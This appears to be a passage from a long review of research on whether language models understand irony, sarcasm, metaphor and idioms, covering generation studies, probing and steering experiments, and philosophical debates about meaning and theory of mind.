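The Rational Speech Act model can quantify this. In the earlier weather example, a woman looks out at a fine day and says, "The weather is terrible!" Her friend at the window gives amazing weather a probability of 0.77. Suppose she instead says it on the phone to someone who can't see the sky and considers terrible, ordinary and amazing weather equally likely. With everything else unchanged, this listener gives terrible weather a probability of 0.72 and amazing weather only 0.22, so he takes her literally. A speaker who does this calculation first will use irony only with the friend at the window.

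A model that writes for people therefore needs to predict accurately how they will interpret a remark, and their interpretation may differ from its own. In the party game about scales, Qwen's clues worked better on Qwen than on human guessers. To test deliberate irony directly, researchers could give a model one situation and two listeners who know different things, then ask people in each listener's position what they think the model's remark means.

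### Sarcasm on request

Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, set the simpler task of writing sarcasm of a requested type. Their seven types include polite, deadpan, raging (angry and exaggerated) and brooding (resentment behind a polite front). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100 remarks from a plain prompt and 100 from one that also specified an emotion and how incongruous, shocking and dependent on context the remark should be. One human grader judged that 52 remarks in the first set and 72 in the second matched the requested type.

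When asked for raging sarcasm with the plain prompt, Claude wrote a mild line about staying up until 3 a.m. because sleep is "so overrated". With the detailed prompt, it imagined employees who must document their bathroom breaks, including one who calls writing the reports "a dream come true". In both published examples, Claude made up the conversation as well as the remark, so unlike a speaker in a real conversation, it could choose a situation in which the sarcasm would be obvious.

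According to the paper's summary, human evaluators preferred the detailed prompt's output 38% more often. But that figure is just the ratio of 72 to 52, and those numbers come from a grader who checked the type of each remark and did not compare the two sets for wit or clarity.

Brooding and manic sarcasm were the hardest types for Claude to write. The brooding category may be unclear. When four people sorted 690 sitcom lines into the seven types and "not sarcasm", a fifth person agreed with their verdict on only 39% of the brooding lines. Agreement on the manic lines was 75%, so an unclear definition is less likely to explain Claude's difficulty with that type. Gao and colleagues suggest that manic sarcasm depends on a voice that sounds too enthusiastic to be sincere. Models also had trouble sorting the lines. The best of them, Gemini 2.5, had a macro-F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the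 fifth person.

Automatic scores are weaker evidence than even one human grader's scores. *ViSP* (2025) presents a system that writes sarcastic text for images. Its output averaged 0.90 for sarcasm on an automatic scorer, compared with 0.74 for the original dataset's text, and the paper concludes that the output is better. But an automatic scorer had also rewarded the system during training, so the system may have learned to produce whatever such programs detect most easily. A dry remark that the right reader would enjoy could well score lower than a blatant one.

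Some studies have asked listeners to rate how sarcastic synthetic speech sounds. In *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (2025), the average rating was 3.8 when the system used a text representation adapted to sarcasm and 3.1 when it used one without that information. Such ratings normally run from 1 to 5. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) had 66 listeners rate how sarcastic and how natural speech sounded, using 24 sentences, each in eight versions that differed in pitch variation, loudness and duration. Because the wording of each sentence stayed the same, any difference in ratings between its versions must come from the voice.

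### Metaphors from people and models

A metaphor has to be apt and preferably new, but unlike irony, it doesn't have to sound insincere. In Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, 24 models outscored 24 people on a test of inventing words and metaphors when a program scored the answers. But when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that people were more inclined to extend the language, while models tended to work within its existing patterns.

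Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, used human raters on a much larger scale. They had 644 people write metaphors for a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or show, and a messy room. Some wrote alone. Others first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. Another group wrote their own metaphors and received suggestions only for the explanation. Then 351 raters scored the results from 0 to 100 without knowing whether AI had helped.

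Metaphors written with GPT-4o's ideas scored 3 to 4 points higher for aptness and explanation. They also scored nearly 5 points higher for novelty and surprise when the writer was a native English speaker, but other writers showed no significant gain. The weakest metaphors generally improved more than the best ones. This suggests GPT-4o's ideas were often at least as good as an average writer's own. However, the gains are small, and the raters did not score metaphors written entirely by models.

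The suggestions also made the metaphors more alike. Dong and Yakura turned each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar it was to the average of the others on the same topic, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity rose from 0.42 without help to 0.46 with GPT-4o's ideas for native speakers, and from 0.40 to 0.45 for other writers. It hardly changed for people who used GPT-4o only for the explanation.

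The researchers also had three models write metaphors themselves, with prompts that described each real participant's background. Every model's set was more uniform than every human set. The most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a similarity of 0.53 even when the model wrote some metaphors in participants' native languages and translated them. Readers would notice this uniformity only after seeing many metaphors from the same model. It doesn't make any single metaphor worse, but repetition turns fresh comparisons into stock phrases. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choices reduced the similarity to about 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini went lower, at a setting where about one word in seven was gibberish.

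## What can be seen inside the network

Two models can give the same answers to every story about irony but reach them differently. One may follow the crude rule that praise after a bad event is ironic, while the other works out what the speaker believes. New stories can sometimes reveal the difference, but a model may pass those too by using a cue left in the text. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes a similar problem in practical reasoning. A model that always answers as if a constraint applies will be right whenever it does, without having inferred anything.

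Researchers also examine the network itself. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and another component, the MLP, transforms each token's numbers separately. Anyone who has a model's files can record or change its activations, but OpenAI and Google don't release the files for GPT-5 and Gemini, so nearly all the evidence comes from smaller open models.

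### Which sentences seem alike

Representational similarity analysis compares which items two systems treat as alike. Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of sentences, once for people and once for a model, and correlate the two sets of distances. If someone rates one sentence 9 for sarcasm and 2 for warmth, and another sentence 6 for both, the distance between them is √(3² + 4²), or 5. A model that rated everything one point higher than people would produce the same distances.

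Bollepally and colleagues used 240 short sentences of six types: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were normal examples, such as "This food is gas" (meaning very good), and half were altered, such as "The gas is food". Each of 211 students rated about 32 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. Four models rated all 240. The table shows the models' overall correlations with the students' ratings under the more detailed of two prompts.

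| | Average ratings | Distances between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that models can give similar answers to people while organising meaning differently, particularly for idioms and slang. Some of the gap between the columns may arise because averaging twenty sentences cancels out noise that remains in the distances between single sentences. It is also unclear how far the models fall short, because the paper gives two ranges for the agreement on distances between two halves of the human group, 0.95 to 1.00 and 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4's correlations for the different types of normal sentence, between 0.60 and 0.85, are well below the first range but overlap with the second.

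The researchers compared Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size. Between the two larger models, the correlation of distances rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm and from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang. For emotional sentences, correlations across the three models ranged from 0.70 down to 0.31. But each model belongs to a different generation of Gemma, and the two larger ones are almost the same size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

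More importantly, these distances are between ratings, which are answers, so the study doesn't look inside the models. Researchers can apply the same method to activations, but a close match would show only that a model arranges sentences much as people do, not that it uses this arrangement to interpret them.

### Reading a property from the activations

In probing, researchers run labelled sentences through a model, save the activations, and train a simple classifier to predict each sentence's label from its activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

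In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) tested whether the internal representations of BERT and two similar models could be used to tell if a word was metaphorical. They ran the same test on an untrained network with random weights. Half the examples in each dataset were metaphorical, so guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Random network | BERT | ELECTRA |
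|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (web and news text) | 74.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| VUA, all kinds of word | 65.9 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| VUA, verbs | 66.0 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| TroFi (51 verbs) | 67.3 | 68.6 | 68.1 |

The random network did surprisingly well, probably because its activations still identify the word, and a probe can learn that certain words are usually metaphorical in a given dataset. Only the gain over this baseline reflects what a model learned from text, and on TroFi there was almost none. Information about metaphor was easiest to extract from the middle layers. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that a metaphor shows up as a contrast between a word's basic meaning, which is clearest in early layers, and its context, which becomes clearer later.

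A probe trained on English examples in a multilingual model scored 84% in Russian, 79% in Spanish and 76% in Farsi, compared with 50 to 53% for a random network. Transfer between English datasets was weaker. A probe for BERT that scored 84% on LCC scored only 59 to 62% on the other three. The data for the four languages followed one set of annotation rules, while the English datasets had different rules and covered different kinds of word.

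Even a probe that transfers well between datasets may not detect a single property. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B for rhetorical questions, which resemble irony in that the speaker asks for an answer without wanting one. Probes trained on tweets and tested on Reddit comments, or the reverse, scored a random rhetorical question above a random genuine one about 70 to 80% of the time.

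But probes trained on different datasets often ranked different questions highest. The number of questions that two top lists shared, divided by the number of distinct questions across both, was often below 0.2. For two lists of 100 questions, that means at most 33 in common. Some probes responded to a stance that ran through a long argument, and others to the form of a single sentence. A probe for irony could likewise combine several cues.

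A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information. In the audio models that Peng and Nuchged studied, for example, the internal states often revealed the tone of voice, but the answers mostly did not reflect it.

### Changing the activations

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the shift from observing correlations to testing causes in this way as a change of paradigm. A knockout replaces a component's activity with zero or an average. Patching copies activations from one sentence into another. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to push the model towards some property:

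new activation = old activation + α × (average for metaphors − average for literal sentences)

Here α sets the size of the change to the activations. If the model's answer changes as a result, those activations affect it. This alone doesn't show what they represent, because a large enough change to the activations can alter almost any answer.

In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) studied seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They patched activations between paired sentences, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", while the model labelled one of them literal or metaphorical. Apart from the changed word and the end of the prompt, the full stop after the sentence mattered most, so the model seems to gather the relevant information there.

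The researchers then steered the models on phrases the models had labelled wrongly. This corrected 54 to 88% of the errors, depending on the model. The result measures control over the answer more than understanding, because there were only two labels and the researchers chose which way to steer.

Steering also changed how the models explained an adjective. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters first explained "icy", said of a pavement, as "extremely cold and slippery", but after steering it gave "extremely cold and unfriendly". This is stronger evidence because it suggests that the direction does more than make the word "metaphoric" more likely. The effect was weaker on this task, though. At five times the original strength, steering turned 26 to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, and only 3 to 28% of metaphorical explanations into literal ones. Li and colleagues used short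 English sentences with a fixed pattern, so it is unknown whether the same direction matters in a poem or a conversation.

Their results also show that a model may make little use of a direction found by probing. In the same Llama model, pushing literal adjectives along the difference between the averages had a normalised effect of 0.47. Pushing them along the direction learned by a standard probe had an effect of 0.05, although that direction was chosen to separate literal from metaphorical sentences.

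### Two readings of an idiom

Researchers can trace idioms in more detail because they can specify the competing readings in advance. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* follows both readings of unfinished sentences, such as the one about kicking the bucket, through Llama 3.2-1B. For each idiom, the researchers added up the probabilities of 20 next words that suit the figurative reading and, separately, of 20 that suit the literal one.

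They first replaced activations at the idiom with averages. Doing this to the attention heads of layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. Replacements after layer 4 had little effect. In the reverse experiment, they copied activations from the early MLPs and 20 attention heads into the plain sentence "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the figurative total rose by 0.17 and the literal total fell by 0.29, though results varied widely between sentences. Copying random components changed either total by less than 0.01.

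From there, the two readings take partly separate routes to the end of the sentence. One route passes through the word "because" and mainly carries the figurative reading, while a more direct route bypasses that word and mainly carries the literal one. When the researchers replaced the literal content on the direct route, the literal total fell by up to 0.25, but removing the figurative content there lowered the figurative total by at most 0.10.

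An earlier sentence can weaken the figurative reading without stopping the model from retrieving it. After a context that suited the literal meaning, knocking out an early MLP still lowered the figurative total by 0.33, compared with up to 0.62 after a figurative context. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then moved the model towards the literal reading. If larger models work similarly, this might help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 so often chose the idiomatic meaning of phrases that were meant literally. Nobody outside the companies that make those models can trace their internal processing to check.

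*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) used a different technique on Gemma 2-2B and also found the figurative meaning in early layers. It compared the activations for "That was a piece of cake" with those for "That was easy", using a measure that equals 1 when they point in the same direction. By layer 4 the similarity was about 0.6, while for near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake" it stayed below about 0.45. Information passed between the words of the idiom in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged just afterwards.

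Some attention heads were active for many idioms, but each idiom had its own direction in the space those heads use to match words. Gomes therefore found no general "idiom direction" comparable to the one for metaphor. One would expect this if the model stores each phrase separately, as a person does when learning idioms one by one.

Both studies replaced activations, which can put a network into a state that ordinary text never produces. The network's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

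### Damaging theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered a model's parameters, also called weights. They estimated which weights most affected answers to false-belief stories, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and set the remaining ones to an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, lowered scores. Random changes had no such effect.

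The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change. The average covers eight kinds of story, including versions in which the character knows the truth. The last column covers only the story in which the character can't see inside a mislabelled bag.

| | Average | Mislabelled bag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, base | 61.7 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B, instruction-tuned | 60.8 → 51.7 | 87.5 → 96.0 |
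| Qwen2.5, 7B, base | 66.9 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, instruction-tuned | 38.3 → 38.1 | 18.5 → 54.5 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 74.0 → 73.0 |

The two tuned models got better at the classic false-belief question, but the tuned Llama fell from 41% to 17% on stories in which the character can see what is in the bag. It seems to have become more inclined to answer with whatever was on the label, which is right in the false-belief stories but wrong when the character can see inside. Wu and colleagues reported results from the most damaging setting for each model, which makes the effects look larger.

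Most of the altered models did worse at copying text and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as well as on theory of mind. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the way the models encode the position of each word. Jamba, which doesn't use that encoding, was hardly affected. A model that encodes word positions poorly will have trouble with any story, so the experiment doesn't show that any part of the network is devoted to reasoning about other minds.

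*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how a model computes what characters believe, rather than where in the network this happens. It describes how the model copies a piece of information to two places in a story and later uses one copy to find the other, somewhat like a reference number written on both a ticket and a coat. Several of these steps together let the model recall what each character believes. The same mechanism could serve many tasks that involve looking something up, much as the components Sahin and colleagues found respond to outdated photographs as well as outdated beliefs.

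### Sarcastic praise, and what a user wants

There is some evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet has a component linked to sarcasm. Anthropic used a second network to break the model's activations down into millions of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Willison's post *Scaling Monosemanticity*, named after Anthropic's paper, quotes the paper's mention of "a sarcastic praise feature". Judging by the name alone, the feature could respond to the speaker's attitude or to gushing words near bad news.

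*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examines something closer to a speaker's aims, though it does not test irony. In the test, a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final message is identical in both cases, and only an earlier clause shows which the user wants. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations identified the user's wish every time, even with wordings that were not in the probe's training data. A classifier that counted words did no better than chance on those new wordings.

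When the user only implied the wish, by mentioning that the birdhouse was a present for their mother or was going into a portfolio, probes were still right 87 to 95% of the time in six models. Counting words was enough to be right 65% of the time, so vocabulary could explain part of this result.

When users wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested advice. Steering the model's internal activations raised the figure to 98%, and none of 48 random changes of the same size had as large an effect. Plainly instructing the model about the user's wish raised it to 93%. Telling the model to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model processed the prompt as a request for help.

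Three of the six models showed this gap between what their activations contained and what they did. The others already followed the wish 82 to 93% of the time. Kwon also tested for whether users wanted support or a solution to a problem. Probes partly recovered that wish, at 71 to 86%, but steering along the direction they found worked no better than random pushes, so there is no evidence that the models used that direction.

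### A test for the speaker's attitude

Finding that a model registers a wish for praise does not show that it registers irony, because Kwon's users mean what they write. A component that detects clashes would respond to Amy's remark about the opera whether it was an error, a lie or irony. A representation of her attitude would have to distinguish the three, and it should also appear when an ironic speaker's words are true, as in the mother's remark about loving children who keep their rooms clean.

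Researchers could train a probe on some of these contrasts and test it on others with different wording. They could then patch activations from the ironic version of a story into the version where Amy lies. If the activations carry Amy's attitude, the model should answer that she is joking and doesn't expect to be believed, and it should reply to her as if she were joking. It should still answer that the show went badly. If the model changed only its verdict from "lie" to "irony", the patch might just have pushed it towards a label. Random changes of the same size should not have these effects, and neither should activations from stories about outdated photographs.

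None of these studies ran such a test on irony, and perhaps nobody has published one yet. The stories by Guo and colleagues would be a good starting point for one.

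## What would count as understanding

Even if someone ran that experiment and it worked perfectly, people would still disagree about whether models understand, because they mean different things by the word. Some think a model that learns from text can't understand, some object to the way models reach their answers, and some think researchers are applying the wrong standard.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

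*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent a speaker can use e to convey, and defines understanding as working out i from e. Bender and Koller distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever anyone uses the words. "Lovely weather" has the same conventional meaning in sunshine and in a downpour, but the speaker's intent differs.

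1. To understand an expression is to recover what the speaker intends by it.
2. Such intentions concern something outside language, such as an object, an event or a state of mind.
3. A model that learns only to predict text sees expressions and nothing else.
4. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to learn which intentions go with them.
5. So such a model can't learn to understand.

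They illustrate it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to defend herself with only a few sticks, and the octopus can't help.

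The best replies target step 4. Hu and colleagues point out that text often records what people do after a hint and how they feel when they are being ironic. Bender and Koller come close to granting this for computer code. They argue that a model can't learn to run programs just by reading them, but accept that published code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. They say a learner could pick up meaning from these tests if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't obvious why the learner would need that help. A model can best predict the number at the end of a test by working out what the function returns, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is.

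*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues more generally that a model will predict the rest of a document better if it can infer the writer's beliefs, desires and intention from the opening. The model has only the words, but the words express an intention that the writer formed to suit those beliefs and desires. A critic who describes booing and then writes "What a brilliant performance" will probably go on to complain, so a model that infers the critic's attitude will tend to predict the next sentences better than one that takes the praise literally.

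Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single unnamed author. Halfway through a new article, the network's activations revealed the author's type 98% of the time. When he set the initial activations to the average for one type, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. He also cites a 2017 experiment with 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit of a network tracked whether a reviewer was pleased. That unit predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network was trained without ratings, and fixing the unit's value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

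Andreas acknowledges that these results are narrow. In the encyclopedia, an author's belief is just a habit of writing certain sentences, so Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the network had learned another pattern in text. In the reviews, cheerful words usually come from satisfied customers. Ironic praise pairs cheerful words with a dissatisfied customer, but Andreas doesn't report how the unit responded to it. Still, his argument makes step 4 an empirical claim, because text carries some information about why people wrote it, and only experiments can show how much of that information a model recovers.

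The argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict text, which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. They say it doesn't apply to systems that also learn from reading-comprehension questions with marked answers, and that text paired with photos could teach some aspects of meaning. Today's chatbots also learn from human preferences, and a rater who prefers a reply that correctly interprets a joke gives the model some information about what the joker meant.

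Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that Bender and Koller support their claim with output from GPT-2, which answered a plea for help against a bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice. This weakens their example more than their argument, which is about what a model could learn from any amount of text.

### Knowing a language and thinking with it

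Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence means getting the language itself right, including grammar and the meanings of words and their combinations. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation.

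Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond to sentences don't respond when people do arithmetic or reason about other people's minds. Some people who lose almost all their language after brain damage can still play chess and handle complex social situations. Mahowald and colleagues argue that predicting the next word is enough for formal competence but doesn't seem to be enough for functional competence.

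They divide pragmatics between formal and functional competence. Sarcasm, jokes and hints engage the brain's theory-of-mind areas more than literal speech does, so the social reasoning behind them belongs to functional competence. Other pragmatic skills may depend mostly on the language areas. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention* describes a similar division. Autistic people generally understand indirect requests well, perhaps because a familiar opening such as "Can you…?" shows what the speaker wants, but they differ from other people in how they understand irony. If models learn mainly from conventional forms, they too should handle such requests better than irony.

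When Mahowald and colleagues wrote, models were much better with metaphors than with sarcasm. That gap has since closed for at least one model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, which matched native speakers on irony in television dialogue. This doesn't refute them, because they expected functional competence to take more than next-word prediction, and developers give models like Gemini a good deal of further training. The base models that Yu and colleagues tested are a better challenge to that view, since they interpreted indirect answers well above chance without any tuning, though some of those answers, such as "Is the pope Catholic?", are stock phrases.

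Other studies support the idea that the two abilities develop separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested six small models from the Pythia family and found that grammar improved early and then levelled off, while functional skills lagged behind. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 0.82 on grammar and 0.76 on a mix of tests covering physical common sense, tracking situations and spotting absurdities. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* followed a model that began to write well-formed prose after 5 to 13 billion tokens of training, with no matching jump in its mathematics and common-sense scores. Neither set of functional tests covered irony.

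Mahowald and colleagues suspect that a model with human-like command of language would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for formal and functional ability. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that if models already have separate mechanisms and still struggle with functional tasks, separation isn't enough. A single shared mechanism wouldn't prove that a model lacks understanding either, since, as Mahowald and colleagues accept, a system built quite differently from the brain could in theory behave the same way.

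### Reading minds and relying on cues

A third argument is that models don't understand irony because people understand it by working out what the speaker believes and intends, while models only respond to cues such as a clash between cheerful words and a bad event. Both premises are open to question.

Hu and colleagues offered two explanations for the models' good scores in their 2022 test, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. The models may have nothing like theory of mind and rely on cues in the language, in which case people may not need to think about minds for some of these tasks either. Alternatively, training may have given the models a rough, heuristic theory of mind, because text is full of people's beliefs, feelings and desires, and keeping track of them helps a model predict what comes next. Even then, the models might not need this ability for the test.

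The premise about people is also open to doubt. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, argue that "irony" describes a relation between two sentences, such as "Nice T-shirt" and "This is a lousy T-shirt", not a mental process. Grice showed how a rational speaker could use the first to convey the second, but left open how a listener arrives at that meaning. A parent who sees a teenager roll their eyes might grasp the point without considering what the teenager believes. From their review of experiments, Katsos and Kissine conclude that whether people reason about minds depends on the situation and on the listener's age and neurotype (whether they are autistic, for example). Kissine (2016), in *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control*, argued that interpretation can happen unconsciously, without representing anybody's mental state.

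Bambini and Lecce (2025) also found mixed evidence in *At the heart of human communication*, their introduction to a collection of studies on the subject. In children up to the age of eight or nine, the ability to tell sincere, ironic and deceitful remarks apart seemed fairly independent of theory of mind. Understanding metaphor was linked to theory of mind in middle childhood, but the link faded towards the age of ten. Brain imaging supports the connection more firmly than behavioural evidence does, and some contributors still hold that understanding irony requires advanced theory of mind.

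A weak link with theory-of-mind scores doesn't prove that people rely on simple cues, because those tests may measure a different ability. Even if people often rely on such cues, they can set them aside. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people became much less likely to call Amy's praise ironic when she was trying to deceive the director, while the models' answers hardly changed. It would be unfair to require a model to reason about minds every time, but it is reasonable to ask whether it can do so when the usual cue misleads.

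Part of the dispute is about what "having" theory of mind means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. They imagine a robot whose only rule is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass a standard test of self-recognition if it were placed in front of a mirror with a red dot on its forehead. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly cite matching answers, while those who deny it cite altered stories meant to reveal how models reach their answers.

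Psychologists also disagree about what computation people use, which makes it hard to require that models use the same one. Some think people use a theory of how minds produce actions to reason backwards from actions to mental states. Others think people simulate what they would do themselves, or link visible features directly to mental states.

### Whose intentions matter

Grice's account sets different requirements for listeners and speakers. In an example from *The social dimension of mindreading*, an elderly customer tells a watch salesman that she has lost her watch, and he shows her one he has for sale. To understand her, he has to recognise what she wants him to understand, but he doesn't need to communicate anything himself. A speaker must intend the listener to form a certain belief, and to do so partly by recognising that intention. Someone who denies that models have such intentions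 could therefore accept that a model understands irony, while denying that it can be ironic itself.

Philosophers disagree about whether models can perform speech acts. Gvoždiak cites Gubelmann, who argues that models can't yet promise or request, and Williams and Bayne, who allow that models might make assertions. Elsewhere Gubelmann argues that words get their meaning from a community's norms, and that a model can learn these norms from the traces they leave in text. On that view, it matters less that the octopus knows nothing about coconuts.

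Gvoždiak would also change the standard for listeners. Grice's maxims assume rational partners who care about truth, whereas models produce probable words, so he thinks testing models against the maxims is biased. He prefers probabilistic accounts, especially the Rational Speech Act model, because they treat interpretation as a matter of degree and communication as choosing words that serve a goal well. The version published in 2026 keeps this proposal.

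The alternative departs less from Grice than it appears to, because the Rational Speech Act model still starts from the literal truth of the words and gives the speaker goals. It also doesn't automatically describe language models. In the experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, language models had the right expectations about prices but failed to combine them as the formulas require. A human standard is also worth keeping for a practical reason when a language model interprets what people say. An ironic user wants it to recognize what she means, however it produces its own words.

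Gvoždiak is more convincing when he warns against drawing conclusions about all models from one, or about all languages from English. He also argues that a person and a model can never share a context, because their background assumptions aren't comparable. That seems too strong for irony, where the shared assumption may be simply that it is raining.

*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* asks which abilities a system has and whether they are enough for understanding. It rejects the choice between a parrot that understands nothing and a mind that understands fully, but it does not conclude that models understand.

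### Five criteria

Five kinds of evidence can bear on whether a model understands irony, figurative language and implied meaning: accuracy, transfer to new forms, correct responses when only someone's knowledge changes, calibrated uncertainty, and causal evidence from inside the network. If understanding irony just means reliably identifying what the speaker means, the first four could be enough. If a model must infer that meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, the fifth matters too. The philosopher John Searle attributed his own understanding of English to his biological structure, and on that view none of this evidence would settle whether a model understands.

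High accuracy shows that a model gives the expected answers to one kind of question, which may be all a user needs. It doesn't show how the model found them, as the robot at the mirror illustrates. Hu, Sosa and Ullman add that companies may use new test questions to update closed models, which can then look more capable while their method stays the same. Low accuracy is ambiguous too. GPT-4 did badly on one test of social blunders because it didn't commit to an answer the story left open. Without scores from people on the same questions, it's hard to rule out that a failure came from an unclear question or a disputed answer.

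A test of transfer uses irony, such as literally true remarks or negative words about a good event, that the model can't handle with a familiar rule. If the model succeeds, it isn't just applying the crude rule about praise or, if the items are new, remembering them, but it may be relying on a larger set of patterns. Failure shows that the ability is limited, but the new items may also require something extra, as Ullman's transparent bag required knowledge about materials.

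After Amy and Cathy have sung off key, Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." A test of the third criterion would change only who knows what in this example.

| Who failed to hear the wrong notes | Likeliest reading of Amy's remark |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Irony |
| Amy | An honest mistake |
| Cathy | A lie, perhaps a kind one |
| An usher in the corridor | Irony |

The last row is a control. A model that treats any mention of not hearing as a sign of sincerity would change its answer for the usher too. Getting all four right, across many stories and wordings, would show that the model connects the remark with what the right person knows. It wouldn't show that the model represents this knowledge as a belief, because it could have learned a rule about speakers, listeners and bystanders.

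Guo and colleagues found that models can recognise a lie and still call it ironic, so a researcher should also ask the model for a reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting another agent's mental state from adapting one's own behaviour to it. A model that identifies the lie but answers as though Amy were joking has predicted her mental state without adapting its behaviour to it.

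A model is calibrated if 70% of the remarks to which it gives a 70% chance of irony are ironic. Suppose ten people post "i love doing laundry", seven of them sarcastically. One model gives each post a 0.7 probability of being sarcastic, and another gives each 0.99. Both label every post sarcastic, so both are right 70% of the time. But the average squared gap between probability and outcome, counting a sarcastic post as 1 and a sincere one as 0, is 0.21 for the first model and 0.29 for the second.

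A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which doesn't require understanding individual remarks. On a test where half the remarks are ironic, a model that always gives a 50% probability of irony is perfectly calibrated. To show understanding, a model must also give higher probabilities to the ironic remarks than to the others. Poor calibration may only reflect overconfidence, which a simple adjustment of the probabilities could correct. Grice noted that some implicatures are indefinite. For those, it makes more sense to compare the model's probabilities with the range of interpretations that people give.

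As an example of causal evidence, Andreas describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers changed a network's representation of a beaker from full to empty. The network then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. For irony, researchers could change a model's representation of whether Amy noticed the wrong notes. The model should then treat her remark as a mistake, but its account of the performance should stay the same.

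That result would show that the model uses information about what Amy knows when it interprets her, at least in stories like these. It wouldn't show that people do the same, or that the model does so in long conversations. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since the researchers might have changed the wrong part of the network, or the information might be spread over many parts.
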